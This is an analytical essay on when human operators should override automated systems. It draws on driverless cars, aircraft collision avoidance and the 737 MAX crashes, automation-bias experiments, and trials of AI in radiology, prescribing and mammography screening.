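Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that driverless cars would be safer with less human interference. He told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over during the power cut without a mobile connection, but that regulations required them to have one. The Austin case gives his argument some support, since the car stopped correctly and then set off on a person's advice.

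Waymo's crash record suggests that the cars usually drive well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver on board. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo now claims 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles.

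These differences are probably too large to come entirely from the choice of comparison. But Waymo's own researchers made the peer-reviewed comparison, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. It covers only ordinary streets, not motorways. Deaths are also too rare to compare reliably. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 127 million miles of average driving would lead to only about 1.5 deaths. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus, unless someone is hit.

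The main difficulty for Riggs's argument is that Waymo's cars had remote assistants throughout. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The crash rates measure that combination, so they cannot show how the cars would do alone.

After a crash, people can also take steps that the software might not. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. An assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

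Companies could estimate what remote assistants contribute by simulating what each car would have done without the assistant's answer, much as Waymo did for its safety drivers' interventions in Phoenix. They could then stop asking assistants the kinds of questions whose answers do more harm than good. Outsiders can't check such an analysis while the companies refuse to disclose even how often their assistants intervene.

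## Pilots and automatic flight systems

Aviation authorities often decide in advance whether a crew or an automatic system should prevail, because pilots may have only seconds to act and may lack information that the system has. Sometimes a second crew is also relying on them to follow the system's instructions. But a fixed rule works only if the authorities were right about how the system fails and how people respond.

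### How two aircraft avoid each other

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon each will come closest. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS first alerts the crew to look for it. If the danger continues, it issues an instruction called a "resolution advisory", such as climb, descend or level off, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The instruction is always vertical because TCAS's horizontal data are very noisy, as *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains.

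When both aircraft need an advisory, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The first unit to select a direction sends it to the other, which must select the opposite. If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses. Each unit keeps checking and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

Suppose two aircraft are about to meet at the same altitude, and their collision-avoidance systems advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both crews comply at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft are 750 feet apart vertically after 15 seconds. If one crew stays level instead, they are 375 feet apart. If that crew does the opposite of what its advisory says, both aircraft climb or descend together and the gap stays at zero. One crew's override can therefore cancel the other crew's correct response and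 do more harm than not responding.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's crew got a TCAS advisory to climb and a Swiss air traffic controller's order to descend within seconds of each other. *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), from the aviation news service AIN, quotes the controller as saying, "expedite, I have crossing traffic."

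The German accident investigator BFU reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member said "It says climb" and another answered "He is guiding us down". They descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their advisory. Thirteen seconds before the collision, they reported a "TCAS descent" to the controller. Five seconds later, the Tupolev's crew got a second advisory, to increase their climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

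Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing made the same descent, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The controller's order could also have separated them if the Boeing had stayed level, but the two crews followed different plans.

It is hard to blame the Tupolev's crew alone. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists the BFU's finding that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air navigation company had also tolerated for years one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

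Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control, as the Swiss aviation office FOCA states in *Resolution advisories* (2025). OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, notes an exception for more serious dangers, such as hitting the ground or stalling. The rule makes each crew's response predictable to the other, which neither crew could arrange in the time available. This reason for the rule doesn't depend on TCAS always being better than a controller.

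### How often pilots comply

The rule works only if pilots follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed a year of radar data from crowded European airspace. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, and could score 1,032 of them. The stricter of their two methods compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. The other also allows for the pilot's reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. The table gives the results, which SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises.

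| Method and time after the advisory | Followed correctly | Flown in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
| Strict, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% |
| With allowances, 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
| With allowances, 12 seconds | 54% | 1% |

The strict test at 8 seconds is unfair to pilots. TCAS's designers assume that a pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. From level flight, the aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, so a pilot who did exactly this would narrowly fail. With the same response, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when told to level off would still be climbing slightly after 8 seconds. This probably explains most of the "opposite" responses, since 315 of the 348 were to level-off advisories. OPSGROUP's statement that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction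 is therefore much too alarming.

Only about 55% of crews had responded correctly after 12 seconds by either method, which makes the low compliance harder to explain away. Correct responses left more vertical distance between the aircraft. Airline pilots generally complied better than cargo, military and business pilots.

The study didn't examine why pilots fail to comply, but the kind of advisory may be one reason. About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued as an aircraft approached its assigned altitude quickly with another aircraft at the next level. A crew that already intends to level off may see this as what Lees and Lee would call an unnecessary alarm. But it can't be sure the other crew will also level off where it should. Lack of practice may be another reason. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the rarer advisories to cross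 the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time.

Some Airbus aircraft can fly the advisory automatically, and SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, has studied extending this to other makers' aircraft. The experiment in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) suggests some caution. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Training helped, and an automatic response raised full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

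TCAS is worth having even if pilots don't always follow its instructions. *TCAS RA not followed* (Blajev and Drozdowski) estimates that it reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the crews needed to override the automation. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight, when the wing flaps were retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

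MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack sensor even if the sensor on the other side gave a different reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with a switch on the control wheel. But if the angle still appeared too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds after they released the switch.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) draws on the preliminary accident reports to describe three flights on which a faulty reading triggered MCAS. On the first, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the stabiliser moved several times before the captain noticed that it was moving by itself. He used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and the crew flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

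On 29 October 2018, another crew took off in the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610, with the left sensor still reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew countered it each time. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. If the crew had known what activated MCAS, they would have had a reason to leave the flaps out.

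The FAA, the US aviation regulator, responded in November 2018 with an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches after MCAS had acted twice, and the flight data suggest they used them. But they had not fully undone its movements, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. They also had to trim by hand, which can be very hard when an aircraft is flying fast and badly out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim movements, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

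The three flights suggest what a successful override needs.

| Flight | Knowledge of the system | Recognising the failure | Time and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Boeing had provided no specific MCAS training | The captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself | The crew disconnected the motor and trimmed by hand |
| Lion Air 610 | The same | The crew countered each movement but it kept returning | They did not fully counter the last movements |
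| Ethiopian 302 | The FAA had described the failure and the remedy | The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them | They still had to pull hard, and the motor appears to have come back on |

According to FLYING Magazine, Boeing gave pilots no specific training on MCAS failures because it assumed they would easily recognise one as a familiar stabiliser fault. It also assumed that they would respond at once and need no exceptional skill or strength. On this basis, it classed unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic".

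Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, so its test pilots faced only one problem. In the real flights, the faulty reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A pilot who has just felt a stall warning has reason to keep the nose down, so these warnings may have made MCAS's movements harder to interpret.

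The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers assess all the alerts that a failure could produce, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The NTSB did not analyse the crews' actions in its report, but its criticism applies whether or not they made mistakes, because an aircraft's safety should not depend on every crew immediately diagnosing a confusing failure.

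### Should pilots be able to exceed the limits?

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits, such as how steeply it can bank and how close it can come to a stall. On modern Airbus airliners, the flight computers normally prevent the pilot from exceeding these limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls become heavier near a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by using more force.

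Letting the computers refuse a pilot's command works best when she has to escape a sudden danger. If she sees a hillside ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the aircraft just short of a stall. Without that protection, she has to judge how hard to pull, and she may hit the hill if she pulls too gently or stall if she pulls too hard. If the sensors are right, she gains nothing by exceeding the limit, because an aircraft loses lift beyond the stall.

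The best case for letting pilots override the automatic system's limits is an emergency in which damage to the aircraft is the lesser harm. Airliners must normally withstand manoeuvres of 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) without lasting damage, and 3.75 g without breaking. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, with 300 metres of height left, would hit the ground if it pulled up at 2.5 g, because levelling out would take about 350 metres. At 3.5 g it would take about 210 metres, and the aircraft might be damaged but would probably survive.

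Both designs can mislead a crew when the sensors fail, but a false reading is more dangerous if pilots cannot overrule the response. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The computers can withdraw protection when they detect bad data, but the crew may then lose it during a confusing emergency. This happened in 2009 on Air France flight 447, another A330, after ice blocked its airspeed probes. The pilots stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. French investigators found that the failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

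A firm limit is therefore easier to justify for stalls, provided that several sensors agree, than for structural loads, because exceeding a load limit may save the aircraft. Comparing the two makers' accident rates would not settle the question, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and crews.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

Pilots have to notice when an automatic system is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people do this in simulated flights in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they gave 80 students a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

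When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students with only instruments missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and were always right. The first result allows a better comparison between the groups, because students without the aid received no recommendations that they could wrongly follow.

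The aid modestly improved performance on the other events, according to *Automation*, a NASA abstract of this research. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose people catch 97% of events without an aid and, with one, catch 99% of the events it flags but only 59% of those it misses. They will do better with the aid only if it misses fewer than 1 event in 20, assuming all events matter equally. If it tends to miss the most dangerous ones, it has to be more reliable than that.

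A second person in the cockpit may not prevent these errors. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people flying alone to miss unflagged events and follow wrong prompts. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong prompts, but no less likely to miss events. Bahner and colleagues found that trainees who had experienced an aid's misses later missed fewer events, but were no less likely to follow wrong prompts. People may therefore need practice to learn to check when an aid gives no alert.

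Experienced pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing instrument readings that had never appeared. Investigators should therefore be cautious about pilots' accounts of why they trusted a system.

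Not all such errors are due to laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that operators often miss events because of how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that the particular case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool all matter.

### The automatic landing in Colorado

Sometimes the best choice is to leave the system in control and watch it. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for a while or the cabin loses pressure.

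On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, the first time the system had been used in an emergency.

The pilots were conscious and could have taken over. In a statement published in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to resume control if it malfunctioned. The operator also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which did not let the crew keep some of the automatic functions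 and do the rest themselves.

Their choice makes sense under the override rule. The system appeared to be working, and taking over would have added work in an emergency whose cause they did not know. They could also take over later, as long as they stayed alert and had enough height. But the successful landing doesn't show that they would have done worse by hand, and the explanation comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew. Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating.

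The system also broadcast a false message that the pilot was incapacitated. Another pilot heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency reporting the loss of pressure, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio contact and stopped other traffic from landing. That was the safe response to the information he had. With a button to report "pilots conscious, Autoland flying", the crew could have given him a more accurate picture without having to take control. More crews may soon face the same choice, because US and European regulators have now certified the system for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*).

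## Doctors and automated medical advice

Doctors usually have more time than pilots to decide whether to override an automated system, but they may never find out whether they were right. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a mammogram might not hear that the patient developed cancer two years later. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know the correct answer. Doctors in these experiments sometimes follow incorrect advice, and they also reject advice that is correct.

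### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis.

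| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so each gap also includes the help they got from correct ones. They also had some reason to trust the product, since a system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting its first ten answers right.

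In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI software and once without. On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to help people reject false alarms, but the study had too few very experienced readers to show that it fully protects anyone. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest it doesn't.

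Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But Skitka and colleagues found a similar effect in flight simulations, where students often missed events that their computer aid had not flagged.

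Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI models with a deliberate, systematic bias. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely various causes were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from the biased models lowered their accuracy by over 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points when the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Ordinary models with explanations raised accuracy by just over 4 points.

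On these figures, AI with explanations would still help on average if such a bias affected fewer than about 3 in 10 patients. But the harm would fall on the same kind of patient every time. If a model diagnosed pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80, it could improve a hospital's average accuracy while the oldest patients got worse care.

Those models only interpreted X-rays, whereas a language model can suggest a diagnosis for almost any case. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions if they chose (the model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*). For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors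 scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with errors in the suggestions.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so training did not prevent the problem. Training may have reduced it, but the trial can't show this without an untrained group. The problem is also not unique to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

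A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test would miss copying if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The test also does not show what doctors would do with a wrong suggestion.

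### Rejecting right advice

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal et al. attributed this to two mistakes, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

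Suppose half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. For one patient, a radiologist's reading gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, while the AI gives odds of 9 to 1 against. If she and the AI used separate evidence, she can multiply the odds to get 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of pneumonia. But if the AI has already used everything she noticed and more, her reading adds nothing, and the chance is the AI's 10%. Now suppose she treats the evidence as separate and also gives the AI half the weight it deserves. Halving the weight means taking the square root of the odds, so she treats the AI's 9 to 1 against as 3 to 1 against. This cancels her own reading, so she estimates a 50% chance of pneumonia even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

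When the radiologist and the AI agree, the same mistakes can offset each other. If the AI had given odds of 9 to 1 for pneumonia, the correct probability would be 90%. Treating the evidence as separate would raise her estimate to 96%, but also halving the AI's weight would bring it back to 90%. The mistakes are therefore most harmful when the radiologist and the AI disagree, which is when she has to decide whether to override it.

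### Assigning scans to a person or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each scan either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. As in learning to defer, the aim is to send each case to whichever is likely to do better. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely the best option.

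Suppose an AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 scans, and gets 1% of those and 20% of the other 400 wrong. A radiologist working alone would get 3% of the 600 and 10% of the 400 wrong. The AI alone would make 86 errors and the radiologist alone 58. If the AI read the 600 and the radiologist the 400, they would make 46 errors, and she would have 600 fewer scans to read. Having her read all 1,000 with the AI's predictions would be more accurate only if she then made fewer than 46 errors.

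When a hospital assigns a scan to the AI alone, it loses whatever the radiologist knows that the AI does not. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better when they had the patient's medical history, which the AI did not use. A hospital that left the AI's confident predictions unchecked would therefore miss some cases in which a fact unknown to the AI should overturn its prediction.

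Leaving the decision to software is easier to justify when the question is narrow. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, without a specialist checking its answers. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition.

Radiologists may also change how they use AI as they get to know it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

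This fall could mean that the radiologists had learned how accurate the AI was, had stopped checking carefully, or were worried about how jurors would view an override. Follow-up scans give some evidence about who was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of these overrides probably led to needless treatment with blood thinners, but others may have been correct, since treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks.

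Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI helped a radiologist. This is compatible with the aneurysm experiment, because inexperienced readers may both gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. A hospital can't assume that its junior staff will benefit most, and would have to test people with and without the AI to find out who does.

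### When a language model does better alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have written poor prompts. The trial did not measure which of these happened. The model's score is also weak evidence of how well it would do in a clinic, because someone had already gathered the relevant facts and written them down.

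GPT-4 is now an old model, and later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that training in AI may increase the benefit. But if training makes doctors use a model more, it could also make them follow more of its mistakes, and trained doctors in the Pakistan trial did follow a model's mistakes.

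### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors override drug-safety alerts much more often than the radiologists overrode AI in the embolism study. These alerts appear while a doctor is prescribing and typically follow fixed rules, such as warning whenever two drugs can interact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides judged appropriate varied even more.

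| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

A high override rate may reflect poor alerts rather than poor judgment by doctors. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who responded correctly to every alert would therefore have overridden almost 93% of them. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

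In other cases, doctors were more often at fault. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts, and that only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, doctors overrode 60% of alerts about drug interactions, and 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent other prescribers.

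The two override rates, 78% and 60%, are little help in judging how much the overrides differed in quality. To find out, a hospital has to review a sample of them, which may also show how to improve the alert. In the kidney study, most of the appropriate overrides involved patients whose kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated. An alert that waited for two low readings would sound less often in such cases, but it would also warn doctors later about patients whose kidneys were failing.

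Individual doctors see too few cases to judge some alerts. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor might notice the false alerts, but she has no easy way to count the patients who developed sepsis without an alert, so the hospital has to count them.

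### Loss of skill

If Bainbridge was right that people lose skills they stop using, doctors who get used to AI may do worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopies to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

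Sánchez objects that the comparison was not randomised, so changes in the patients, the season or something else at the centres could explain the fall. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have kept their skill and searched less carefully. In that case, feedback on their detection rates might help more than retraining.

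Learning with AI may have the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six people, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

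The possible harm to unassisted colonoscopies has to be weighed against the benefit of AI when endoscopists use it. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If AI raised this share by 9 percentage points when endoscopists used it and lowered it by 6 when they did not, a centre would detect adenomas in more patients overall by using AI in more than 40% of its colonoscopies. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of routine practice have raised doubts about whether AI helps as much as the trials suggested.

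Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice, but this is harder to arrange in medicine than in a process plant. To practise without AI, an endoscopist has to switch it off for some patients, and may miss an adenoma that it would have detected. Practising on simulators or recorded procedures would avoid this risk, but might not preserve the skill.

### The Swedish screening trial

Some of the best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of 105,934 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to this standard screening and half to screening with Transpara, an AI system for mammograms.

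*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists used AI in breast cancer screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks only at the end.

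*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
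| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that AI reduced them by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it only just succeeded. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the trial was not designed to show that AI was better.

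Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case detecting them led to needless treatment. Screening also detected a larger share of all diagnosed cancers with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%, but detecting a harmless cancer raises that share as much as detecting a dangerous one. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade non-invasive ones. If AI mainly detects dangerous cancers earlier, the women screened with AI should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

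The radiologists often overrode the AI. It labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%, overriding about 400 of the AI's strongest warnings. Recalling all 655 would have increased total recalls by more than a third. Most of the overrides were probably right, because the whole group screened with AI had only 82 interval cancers. Even if all 82 were among the 400 women, about 80% of the overrides would not have been followed by an interval cancer.

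### Why the workflow may have mattered

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a real screening system would produce. MASAI's radiologists also had advantages in how they used the AI. They looked at the images before seeing its marks, and a mark is easy to check because it points to a particular spot. They could send difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. Follow-up tests on the women they recalled also gave them feedback, which Hernström and colleagues suggest may have helped them learn to use the AI. Detection was about 20% higher with the AI among the first 80,000 women, and 29% higher by the end of the trial.

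The AI also assigned a second reader to the examinations with the highest risk, where the extra effort was most likely to matter. This resembles Agarwal and colleagues' proposal, except that a radiologist still read every mammogram. The eye-tracking study suggests that a low score could have made the only reader less careful. If so, the interval-cancer results indicate that this did not cause many more missed cancers overall. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and less experienced readers might be easier to mislead.

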